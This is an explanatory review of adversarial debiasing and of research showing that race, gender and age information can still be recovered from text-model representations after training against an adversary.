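# Bias that remains in models after adversarial training

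## What is adversarial debiasing, and what does it mean for a bias to remain inside a model?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its decisions depend less on a protected attribute, such as race, gender or age, that should not affect them. The model turns each input into a representation, a vector of numbers that it passes to its later layers. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from that vector, while the model learns to do its task well and to make the adversary fail. If the adversary does no better than chance, researchers hope that the representation no longer contains the attribute.

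Researchers first applied adversarial training to fairness in 2015, and it is still in use. Its weakness is that a new classifier, trained on the finished representation, can often still predict the attribute that the training was meant to remove. Embedded bias is the information about that attribute that remains in the representation.

### A CV screener with no gender field

Deleting an attribute from a biased model's input can leave the bias in place, because other inputs can act as proxies for that attribute. The standard example is hiring. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) described Amazon programs, begun in 2014, that gave job applicants one to five stars. The models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates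 of two all-women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms but could not be sure they used no other proxies for gender. According to one person familiar with the project, the technology favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Removing a list of gendered words from a résumé can leave gender information behind, because words that seem neutral, such as "captured", can also hint at gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much of this information remains in real documents. From 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms, they paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, then trained classifiers to tell them apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that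 a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.75 with names, hobbies and words like "waitress" removed. A larger language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text, so the measured amount of remaining gender information depends on the classifier.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more of the words that the larger model relied on, and its score fell to 0.54 after they had removed 40,000 features. That score may overstate how well the deletion worked, because they did not retrain the classifier after each round, and a retrained one might have found clues the old one didn't need. The screening model also began to lose accuracy well before they had removed 40,000 features.

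Gender can also be recovered from newer text after names and other explicit gender markers are removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job profiles, each combined with 40 different names, so that qualifications were identical across genders. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered word endings. A plain logistic regression still identified the gender of the deleted name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against 50% for guessing. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for "specialist", which the models used more often for women. Whether the name was German or Turkish was almost impossible to recover. The gender signal is weaker in real recommendation letters for a medical residency, where *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues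 in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports 63% accuracy after names and pronouns were neutralised.

Since editing the text leaves so much behind, adversarial debiasing intervenes one stage later, on the vector that the model computes from the text.

### The parts and the objective

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a setup in which three components train at the same time. An encoder *h* turns a CV *x* into a vector representation *h(x)*. A task classifier *c* uses that vector to predict the task label *y*, such as whether the candidate suits a managerial post. An adversary uses the same vector to predict the protected attribute *z*, here gender.

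The example also shows why gender gets into the vector. If half the CVs in the training data are labelled "managerial" but few of those belong to women, gender helps to predict the label, so ordinary training leads an encoder to keep it.

Training uses a loss, a number that is large when a prediction is bad. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The adversary minimises its own loss on the attribute:

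$$\min_{adv}\; L(adv(h(x)),\, z)$$

The encoder and task classifier minimise the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss:

$$\min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)),\, y)\; -\; \lambda\, L(adv(h(x)),\, z)$$

Because of the minus sign, anything that makes the adversary worse counts as an improvement for the encoder. The task term is also necessary, because without it the encoder could output the same vector for every CV, which would defeat any adversary but be useless for the task.

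To check the result of adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg freeze the encoder, compute vectors for a set of texts, and train a new classifier on those vectors to predict *z*. They call this classifier the attacker; other papers call it a probe. It has no access to the original text or the encoder. If it beats chance on unseen examples, the attribute has leaked. If no such classifier can beat chance, the attribute is guarded. Guardedness is harder to establish than a leak because it is a claim about every classifier that anyone might train, while one successful attacker is enough to show a leak.

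### One step of gradient reversal

The two objectives push the encoder's weights in opposite directions, but ordinary training software can handle both in one pass by using what *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) called a gradient reversal layer. A gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

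In a simple example, an encoder has a single weight, *w* = 0.5, attached to the word "captured". One CV contains the word once, so its representation is 0.5. The candidate is a man, and the historical label is "hired". The task classifier multiplies the representation by 1 and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function, giving 0.622 for "hired". The adversary multiplies the representation by 2 and applies the same function, giving 0.731 for "man".

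The gradient with respect to *w* is −0.378 for the task loss and −0.538 for the adversary's loss. Both are negative, so a larger *w* would lower both losses and improve both predictions. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns −0.538 into +0.538. The encoder receives the sum of this and the task gradient, +0.160, so at a learning rate of 0.1, *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.484.

The adversary and the task classifier update in the ordinary way, so the adversary's multiplier rises from 2 to 2.013 and the classifier's from 1 to 1.019. On a second pass over the same CV, the adversary's probability for "man" is 0.726, slightly lower than before even though its weight has improved. The probability for "hired" also falls, from 0.622 to 0.621, because the same word helped with both predictions and the encoder cannot weaken it as a clue to gender without weakening it as a clue to hiring.

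Only the encoder's step depends on λ:

| Setting | Gradient reaching *w* | New *w* |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal layer | −0.915 | 0.592 |
| λ = 0 | −0.378 | 0.538 |
| λ = 0.5 | −0.109 | 0.511 |
| λ = 1 | +0.160 | 0.484 |
| λ = 2 | +0.698 | 0.430 |

λ sets how much weight training gives to making the adversary fail, relative to performing the task. When λ is zero, the adversary has no effect on the encoder. In this example, the weight on "captured" grows when λ is below about 0.7 and shrinks when it is above. Leaving out the reversal is worse than having no adversary, because the encoder would then learn to make gender easier to predict.

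λ only scales the gradient from the current adversary, though, so no value of λ guarantees that gender will be removed. If the adversary's multiplier had been 0 instead of 2, the reversed gradient would also have been 0, and "captured" would have stayed in the representation at any λ.

### Which kind of fairness?

Suppose the method worked perfectly. What would follow for the decisions depends on the criterion one has in mind, and two come up constantly. Demographic parity holds when the model gives each outcome at the same rate in every group, for instance when it shortlists the same share of men as of women. Equalized odds holds when, among people with the same true label, the prediction is independent of the group, so that suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of a place on the shortlist, and likewise unsuitable men and unsuitable women. (Equality of opportunity is the half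 of this that concerns one label only, usually the favourable one.)

Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are labeled "suitable", a model that reproduces the labels exactly satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it rates 60% of the men and only 30% of the women as suitable.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, connect demographic parity and equalized odds to the representation. If the representation is statistically independent of the attribute, demographic parity follows, because a decision computed from the representation alone cannot contain information that the representation lacks. If the two are instead independent among examples with the same label, equalized odds follows. Both results require exact independence, which is a much stronger condition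 than an adversary performing at chance level.

### Early history, 1991 to 2018

The idea of an adversary that measures dependence is older than its use in fairness. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on codes whose components are independent of one another. Its direct inspiration was Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient-reversal work. They wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which collection a picture came from.

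Edwards and Storkey trained the adversary to predict a protected attribute instead of the collection. They aimed for demographic parity and tested the method on two datasets. With census records, they predicted income and used gender as the protected attribute. With US hospital records, they predicted readmission and used race. Instead of using a reversal layer, they alternated between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the model. They also used the method to obscure surnames printed over photographs of faces. They write in their abstract that minimising the adversary's performance "ensures there is little or no information in the representation" about the attribute, an assumption that later work challenged.

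Two years later Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, asked which examples the adversary should train on and found that the choice determines the fairness criterion. An adversary trained on people of all incomes pushes the model towards demographic parity, while one trained only on high earners pushes it towards equality of opportunity for high earners. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women had a much stronger and more stable effect than one trained on the skewed original mix. As few as 500 examples with known gender, 1.5% of the training data, were usually enough to shift the fairness measures. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, further developed the link between fairness criterion and training objective for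 the case where one organisation publishes representations and others build classifiers on them. Leftover information matters most in this case because the publisher can't control what those classifiers predict.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the adversary to the model's output and also gave it the true label when the target was equalized odds. On the census data, debiasing raised the share of low-earning women wrongly predicted to have a high income from 2.5% to 6.5%, and lowered the share of low-earning men from 9.2% to 7.0%. The share of high earners the model missed went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gaps narrowed largely because error rates rose for the group that had the lower rate. This adversary constrains only what the output reveals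 about the protected attribute, so the earlier layers of a deeper network could still encode it in full.

The method has changed little since then. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trains a text model with a gradient reversal layer and the same objective, task loss minus λ times adversary loss, plus a term for explanations. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) treats gradient reversal as the foundational adversarial strategy for speech. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to predicting the age of mice from gene activity.

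### Encoded, used, expressed

"The model is still biased" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about adversarial debiasing comes from sliding between them.

A model can encode an attribute, use it, and express bias in its outputs, and each of these needs its own test. The model encodes the attribute if an attacker can predict it from the representation. It uses the attribute if removing or changing that information in the representation would change its predictions. It expresses the bias if its outputs differ between groups, either in how often each group gets a favourable decision or in how often the model errs.

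A bias can be encoded in a model without being used much, and expressed in its results without much use of the encoded information. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on frozen representations of 230,697 chest X-rays to detect findings such as fluid around the lungs. A patient's sex was easy to predict from the representation, with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting the part that sex predicts linearly lowered the AUROC for the medical findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered the AUROC for the findings by 0.018. Accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, while removing race changed accuracy by only 0.0015. Sex was therefore encoded but barely used, and the racial gap appeared with little reliance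 on encoded race. These results cover only linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so the information could still be used in nonlinear ways.

The opposite combination, use without expression, is also possible. Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem in which the inputs are a protected variable *r* and a measurement *u* that tends to be higher when *r* is. The ordinary model gave both inputs a weight of 0.7, while the debiased model gave *u* a weight of 0.6 and *r* a weight of −0.6. The debiased model satisfied demographic parity by using *r* to cancel the trace of *r* in *u*, which a rule against using the protected variable would have forbidden.

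There is direct evidence of both expression and use in language models for hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender when the prompts included realistic details such as a company's culture page. Editing the models' internal directions that correlate with race and gender reduced the differences to usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. Because the edits changed the decisions, the models must have been using the information they targeted, or something closely entangled with it.

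An attacker's score shows that a characteristic can be recovered from a model, not that the model uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, noted that it remained unclear how to tell whether a model uses the characteristics it encodes. Leininger and colleagues likewise caution that recoverable gender in their résumés is a precondition for discrimination by a screening system but doesn't prove it. Parikh and colleagues point out that a representation might contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal the group, because symptoms or disease rates differ between groups. They add that recoverability depends on the data used for the test as well as on the model.

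If the representation contained nothing about the attribute, the later layers could not use it, and demographic parity would hold. Finding the attribute there does not prove that the later layers use it or that outcomes are unequal, but it removes the guarantee against both, which was the reason for cleaning the representation.

Studies of adversarial debiasing often measure only one of the three. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, applied gradient reversal to a scorer trained on synthetic CVs. They measured the share of the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores who also made the model's top 100. With RoBERTa as the text encoder, the gap in this share between men and women fell from 0.545 to 0.212, a reduction in expressed bias. They trained no attacker on the debiased representation,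 so how much gender it still encodes is unknown. Elazar and Goldberg instead tested for encoding, on tasks with no consequences for anyone. Their attacker had 56.0% accuracy where the adversary had reached 49.0%, but this doesn't show how much bias the model expresses.

### Other meanings of "adversarial"

The term "adversarial" is also used for test sets that contain examples chosen to defeat a shortcut. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may rely on shared words. This is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A test set can expose this reliance with pairs such as "the nurse called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the nurse", which use the same words but differ in meaning. Such a test set measures the model's behaviour but does not by itself change the model.

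In perturbation training, an algorithm searches for small changes to an input that cause the model to make an error, such as altering a few pixel values or replacing a word with a synonym. The model then continues training on the altered inputs with the correct labels. This procedure does not have to involve a protected attribute.

In work on robustness, "adversarial training" usually means perturbation training, but Elazar and Goldberg, among others, use it to mean adversarial debiasing. A claim that bias survives "adversarial training" may therefore be about an encoder trained against a gender classifier or an image model trained on altered pixels, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

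## Can race, gender or age still be recovered from text models after adversarial debiasing?

In most text models that researchers have attacked after adversarial debiasing, a new classifier could still predict the protected attribute better than chance. Its accuracy varies widely. In one collection of tweets, the classifier guesses the author's gender only a percentage point or two better than a coin flip, while in another it still identifies the author's dialect 84.5% of the time. A score slightly above chance is also hard to interpret, because the classifier can learn quirks specific to one dataset. Both the finding and the argument about its meaning go back to the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used in 2018.

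### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg were interested in credit, insurance and hiring decisions, but they knew of no public dataset for these that combined text, task labels and protected attributes. They used Twitter data instead and chose two tasks whose labels required no manual annotation. In the sentiment task, a model predicts whether the emoji deleted from a tweet was positive or negative. In the mention task, it predicts whether a tweet addressed another user, with the user names removed. Neither task is inherently linked to race, gender or age, so leakage in these tasks would suggest that leakage is likely in more sensitive ones too.

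"Race" in these results means something closer to dialect. The labels come from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose compilers had estimated each author's race from location and the words in the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with an estimate above 80% confidence, and used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for non-Hispanic Black and white authors. The label therefore depends partly on the wording, which they acknowledge makes this an extreme case.

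The gender and age labels come from a different dataset, PAN16, which covers 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators assigned the labels using LinkedIn profiles, names, photographs and dates of birth or study. Age is split into two groups, 18–34 and 35 or over.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, updating a vector at each step. The final vector, 300 numbers long, was the representation. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, a small network with one hidden layer, and used the same tweets, roughly 160,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst possible scenario for an attacker, because it has to learn from vectors the adversary helped to clean. They balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

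The attackers reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Task and attribute | Encoder trained to predict the attribute itself | Encoder trained on the task only | Encoder trained on the task against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In the experiment with sentiment as the task and race as the protected attribute, the adversary's accuracy dropped early in training and then stayed around 50% until the end, so anyone looking only at that accuracy would have concluded that race could no longer be recovered.

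That pair is the best-known result and also the one where debiasing worked best. Adversarial training cut the attacker's margin over chance by 59%, from 14.5 points to 6.0. It cut the margin by only 39% for race in the mention task, 22% for age and 16% for gender, so the mention encoder kept most of the gender information it had learned. Task accuracy fell by two or three points in every case except mention and race, where it barely changed. In that case the adversary was still about four points away from chance, so part of the leak was visible during training.

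When Elazar and Goldberg encoded another 166,000 tweets that they had not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

### When the groups differ in their task labels

Real data is seldom balanced in this way. In the earlier CV example, few of the people labelled "managerial" were women. Elazar and Goldberg imitated this imbalance by skewing the training tweets, for instance so that one group wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and 20% in the other. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have scored well on race by detecting the sentiment from the vector and predicting the group that usually goes with it.

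Without an adversary, skewing the data raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 64.5% to 73.5% in the sentiment task and from 71.5% to 73.8% in the mention task. Accuracy on gender rose from 60.1% to 64.0%, while accuracy on age hardly changed (59.4% to 59.7%). Adding the standard adversary to the skewed sentiment task reduced accuracy on race from 73.5% to 60.6%. This was still 10.6 points above chance, nearly twice the 6.0 points left in the balanced data.

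### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

If an identical attacker could find something the adversary missed, the adversary may have been too weak. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen it by enlarging its hidden layer, raising λ, and using an ensemble of adversaries that start from different random weights and are all trained against the encoder at once.

Larger adversaries did not help on sentiment and race. When the adversary's hidden layer had 500 to 8,000 units instead of 300, the attacker scored between 56.2% and 58.1%, always slightly better than against the original adversary. For gender, 8,000 units reduced leakage from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units worked best (54.3%), while 5,000 units gave 60.2%, higher than with no adversary.

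Raising λ had equally erratic effects. At λ = 1.5, the attacker's score on gender fell to 54.9%. For sentiment and race, no value improved on the default of 1, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell to 50%. For age, λ = 5 gave the lowest leakage of any setting, 53.2%, but reduced accuracy on the mention task by several points.

The ensembles did best overall. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, on gender from 58.5% to 54.1% and on age from 57.3% to 55.7%. But two adversaries did worse than one on sentiment and race, where the attacker reached 57.4%, and training became more fragile as more adversaries were added. With five, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the encoder never learned the task.

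On the skewed sentiment data, using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to 58.6%, but using two raised it to 70.8%, and every larger network also raised it. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals, training it for a while before it influenced the encoder, giving it more layers, adding random noise through dropout, and combining the methods, but none of these brought further gain. They concluded that no setting worked best everywhere and none removed the attribute completely. Because they tried fourteen settings on each pair, luck may have contributed to some of the best scores.

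### Where the remaining signal sits

The gap between two identical classifiers, one at chance and one above it, surprised Elazar and Goldberg, and they looked for a cause in the sentiment and race model. (There is also a general argument, from information theory, that a failed classifier cannot establish the absence of information, but it does not say where the information is.)

Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not removed demographic information even from the tweets it was trained on, so overfitting does not explain the leak. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If the encoder had failed only on new tweets, these attackers should have found nothing. Instead, their accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task. On sentiment and race, the attacker beat the adversary by 12.2 points within the training tweets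 and by 5.0 points on the development tweets, whereas overfitting predicts a larger gap on the development tweets.

They then tested how much two parts of the encoder contributed to the leak: the word vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the LSTM that combines them. They built hybrids by swapping these parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained against five. The LSTM trained against adversaries, combined with word vectors trained without one, leaked race at 59.3%. The reverse combination leaked it at 67.8%, slightly more than the encoder trained entirely without an adversary. Most of the leak therefore came from how the LSTM combined words. The hybrids still performed the sentiment task about as well as the original encoders, so swapping the parts had not broken them.

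To find which tweets still revealed the writer's group, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers labelled correctly. Some contain telling words or constructions, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" in one group and "I want to be tan again" in the other. These are real dialect or group markers, but not the most obvious ones, which adversarial training may already have removed.

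One possible reason is that some of these words are rare. A word that appears only a few times in training gets few updates, so the adversary has few chances to make its vector more neutral. Elazar and Goldberg compared words from the consistently classified tweets with words from tweets on which the attackers split evenly, leaving out words found in both. The words from the consistently classified tweets were rarer, by far more than chance would explain. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the explanation concerns the word vectors, which account for the smaller share of the leak.

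### New authors and new kinds of text

A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), whose five authors included Elazar, challenged how the 2018 experiments had measured leakage. It objected that the training and test tweets were random subsamples of one collection. The gender and age data came from only 436 people, so tweets by the same person could appear in both sets, and an attacker might do well by learning the habits of those particular people.

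Barrett and colleagues distinguish prevalent, sample-specific and accidental correlations. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender almost anywhere, so its correlation with gender is prevalent. The word "bling" might indicate one age range in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews, so its correlation with age is sample-specific. An accidental correlation has nothing to do with the attribute and appears only because the data is finite. An attacker exploits all three kinds, and a test on the same sample doesn't distinguish them.

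They re-ran the mention experiments for gender and age with the original code, but set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also tested the trained attackers, without further training, on tweets by 100 newly annotated authors, a Twitter dataset from the labelling company Crowdflower, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance.

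| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, new authors | 67.86 | 53.45 | 56.79 | 53.74 |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92 | 52.57 |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63 | 50.74 |
| Blogs | 50.63 | 55.12 | 50.85 | 49.95 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03 | 50.26 | 50.44 | 49.28 |
| Social media posts | 50.32 | 50.16 | 50.34 | 48.34 |

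Outside the original collection, nearly every figure is close to 50. Surprisingly, even an encoder trained without an adversary seemed to reveal almost nothing about gender or age when the attacker was tested on other datasets. Barrett and colleagues inferred that the mention encoder had probably never held much general information about either, and that the original attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample.

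On new authors from the original collection, however, every attacker stayed above chance, including both attackers on debiased encoders. The attacker predicting age from an encoder trained without an adversary scored 67.86%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that attackers generalise poorly even to new in-domain samples. That statement fits the two other Twitter collections, but both had only gender labels, so age was never tested on a second set of tweets.

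Blogs are the other exception. The attacker on the debiased encoder guessed age with 55.12% accuracy, well above the 50.63% it reached without an adversary. The Crowdflower results are also statistically different from chance, though 50.74% is a trivial margin. The 52.57% on the 100 other authors is larger but not statistically different from chance. The size of the margin is probably a better guide here than statistical significance, but the 52.57% comes from only 100 people, however many tweets they wrote.

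To see what the attackers had learned, Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to rate the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender correctly and most confidently, on a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman). For the encoder trained without an adversary, men's tweets averaged 4.68 and women's 5.69, which was not a significant difference. After debiasing, all 37 of the confidently identified tweets were by men, and they averaged 4.83. A simpler model fitted to imitate the attackers relied on a few dominant phrases before debiasing and on no dominant ones afterwards. The adversary therefore seemed to remove the strongest clues, though even those had no obvious connection with gender or age.

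### What the exchange settles

The 2019 results change how the 2018 gender and age figures should be read. An accuracy of 58.5% on tweets from the same 436 people is weak evidence that an encoder carries gender information that would generalize to other people. After debiasing, accuracy was 53.74% on new authors, and the leakage mostly vanished on other collections. Any claim about leakage now needs a test on people, and preferably kinds of text, absent from the attacker's training data.

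The results do not show that adversarial debiasing works, and Barrett and colleagues call them "orthogonal" to the claim that it can fail to remove bias. If the encoder held little general information about gender before debiasing, finding none afterwards does not show whether the adversary worked.

They also did not test race, the attribute with the most leakage. The closest thing to an out-of-sample test for race is the earlier one on 166,000 new tweets, where the attacker's score went up. Those tweets came from the same corpus and had the same word-based labels, so the test did not cover a new domain.

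An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews either because the reviews' vectors contain no trace of gender or because the trace looks different there. Distinguishing the two would require training a new attacker on the reviews' vectors, which Barrett and colleagues did not do. Transfer is the right test of whether one fixed rule will carry bias from one setting to another, but to find out whether someone with labelled data could recover the attribute from published vectors, one would need to train a new attacker in each domain.

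### BERT on the same tweets

Both papers used an LSTM trained from scratch. Most later text models are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, so they contain more information of every sort before they are trained for a task. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, ran the comparison on the same two Twitter collections with BERT, a widely used transformer encoder. They added a small network, the scrubber, between the encoder and the task classifier, and trained the encoder and scrubber to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible instead of simply reversing its gradient.

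Without an adversary, an attacker predicted race from BERT with an accuracy 31.2 points above chance, compared with 14.5 points for the LSTM. Scrubbing reduced BERT's margin to 8.2 points, while the 2018 ensemble of five had left 4.8 points in the LSTM. The newer method removed far more information about race, but more also remained because BERT had encoded more of it to begin with. The margin for gender fell from 18.5 points to 0.8, and the margin for age from 10.1 to 4.7. For age, the F1 score, which combines a classifier's missed cases and false alarms, was 50.5, the level of random guessing, so F1 alone would not have revealed the remaining margin in accuracy.

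Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to predict the attributes from BERT's output vector before it entered the scrubber, the small network that follows BERT. The F1 score was 69.7 for race, 62.3 for gender and 62.4 for age, compared with 59.0 for age in the model with no adversary. Much of the removal had happened in the scrubber, so anyone who stored or shared BERT's own output would have stored or shared the attribute too.

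Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, give what is probably the more demanding test, since they trained BERT against five adversaries and then kept the best of five new attackers. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the groups so that a large group can't dominate:

| Text | Attribute | Chance | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
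|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies without names or pronouns | Gender | 50 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | Dialect | 50 | 93.0 | 84.5 |
| PAN16 tweets | Gender | 50 | 70.4 | 52.3 |
| PAN16 tweets | Age, five groups | 20 | 53.6 | 31.4 |

Task accuracy hardly changed in any of these. Gender could hardly be recovered from the PAN16 tweets, as with the scrubber. Dialect remained almost as recoverable as before, with a score that varied by about four points from run to run. Hauzenberger and colleagues suspect that the dataset, with some 62,000 tweets, was too small for training all of BERT. When they froze BERT and trained only small inserted layers, the dialect score fell from 82.1% to 65.6%, a large improvement, though dialect could still clearly be recovered.

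Age leakage looked modest in the experiments from 2018 to 2021, which divided users into only two groups. With five groups, an attacker on the debiased model was right more than 1.5 times as often as chance. Training against gender alone also cut the age score, from 53.6% to 34.8%, which Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute to a correlation between age and gender in this dataset. They caution that such methods remove correlations in the observed data and may not generalise to other domains. The 2019 paper had shown the same limit for attackers.

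### Encoders that stay frozen

Many developers take a finished encoder and train only a few layers on top of it. A common choice is DeepMoji, a model trained on over a billion tweets to predict emojis. Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers could predict race from DeepMoji's vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. Encoders trained specifically to predict each attribute were about as accurate.

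Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, kept DeepMoji fixed and trained two layers above it against an adversary, on a skewed mix of the race and sentiment tweets. This barely reduced how accurately a simple linear attacker could recover race from the last hidden layer, from 85.6% to 84.3%. On the model's final output, which contains only its sentiment scores, the attacker's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 61.5%. An ensemble of three adversaries did no better than one on either measure. Han and colleagues attribute this to the adversaries learning much the same thing, because they differ only in their random starting weights. Even when the adversaries were forced to differ, the attacker's accuracy on the hidden layer was 84.5%. They believe an unbiased hidden representation is possible only if the pretrained encoder is included in the adversarial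 training.

Gender can still be recovered from newer encoders after adversarial debiasing. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) tested the method on predicting one of 28 occupations from a biography. It used ready-made text vectors, or embeddings, from a Mistral-based model that led a standard ranking in July 2024. The attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 97.9% to 89.1%. For BERT retrained for the task, the paper cites earlier results in which accuracy fell from 98.0% to 88.6% for gender, and from 87.9% to 78.8% for race in tweets. Hauzenberger and colleagues found a much lower accuracy of 67.2% for gender in biographies before debiasing, probably because they had removed names and pronouns first.

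The attacker's scores vary a good deal around the averages. With the Mistral-based embeddings, the standard deviation of the score was 8 points after debiasing, compared with 0.4 before. Two developers who followed the same recipe could end up with quite different amounts of leakage, so an attacker's result for one trained model isn't reliable evidence about another.

Deleting explicit gender words from a text makes gender harder to predict, but still possible. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared nine embedding models on synthetic CVs and could predict gender from the original biographies with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. After they deleted names, pronouns and titles, accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%, with the highest figure for the larger of two OpenAI models. None of these models was trained with an adversary. When RoBERTa scored candidates for hiring, the share of the best candidates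 it found differed between men and women by 0.212 after adversarial training on the original text, but by only 0.129 after ordinary training on the cleaned text. Adversarial training with gradient reversal therefore seems to have left in some clues as obvious as pronouns.

### A large language model and two of its vectors

The most recent test uses a much larger model. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to summarise hospital stays. They applied gradient reversal against the patient's race as recorded in the hospital files, with five groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also chose the test set more carefully than earlier studies did. No patient appears in both the training and the test data, which meets the requirement to test on new people.

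A language model computes a vector for every token, or piece of a word, in its input. Liu and colleagues applied the adversary to the vector of the last token before the summary begins. On that vector, a linear attacker then scored 20.3% and a small neural network 20.6%, both within the margin of error of chance, and the summaries were nearly as good as without the adversary. But the adversary had little to remove, since the same attackers scored only 23.0% and 21.9% on a model trained without it.

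In the same debiased model, the linear attacker still recovered race about 32% of the time from the average of all the token vectors, which systems often store for search or analysis. Training the adversary directly on the average lowered the figure only to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that clues to race are spread across many tokens and add up in the average. A separate test with gender showed the same pattern, with less leakage from the last token and a great deal from the average.

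The good result also did not last. It came from a version saved after 1,200 training steps, which Liu and colleagues had selected using separate validation data. After 2,000 steps, the neural attacker was back at 22.8%, no better than without the adversary. With 2,500 test cases, the uncertainty is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the rebound is not large, but it undercuts the assumption that longer adversarial training removes more information.

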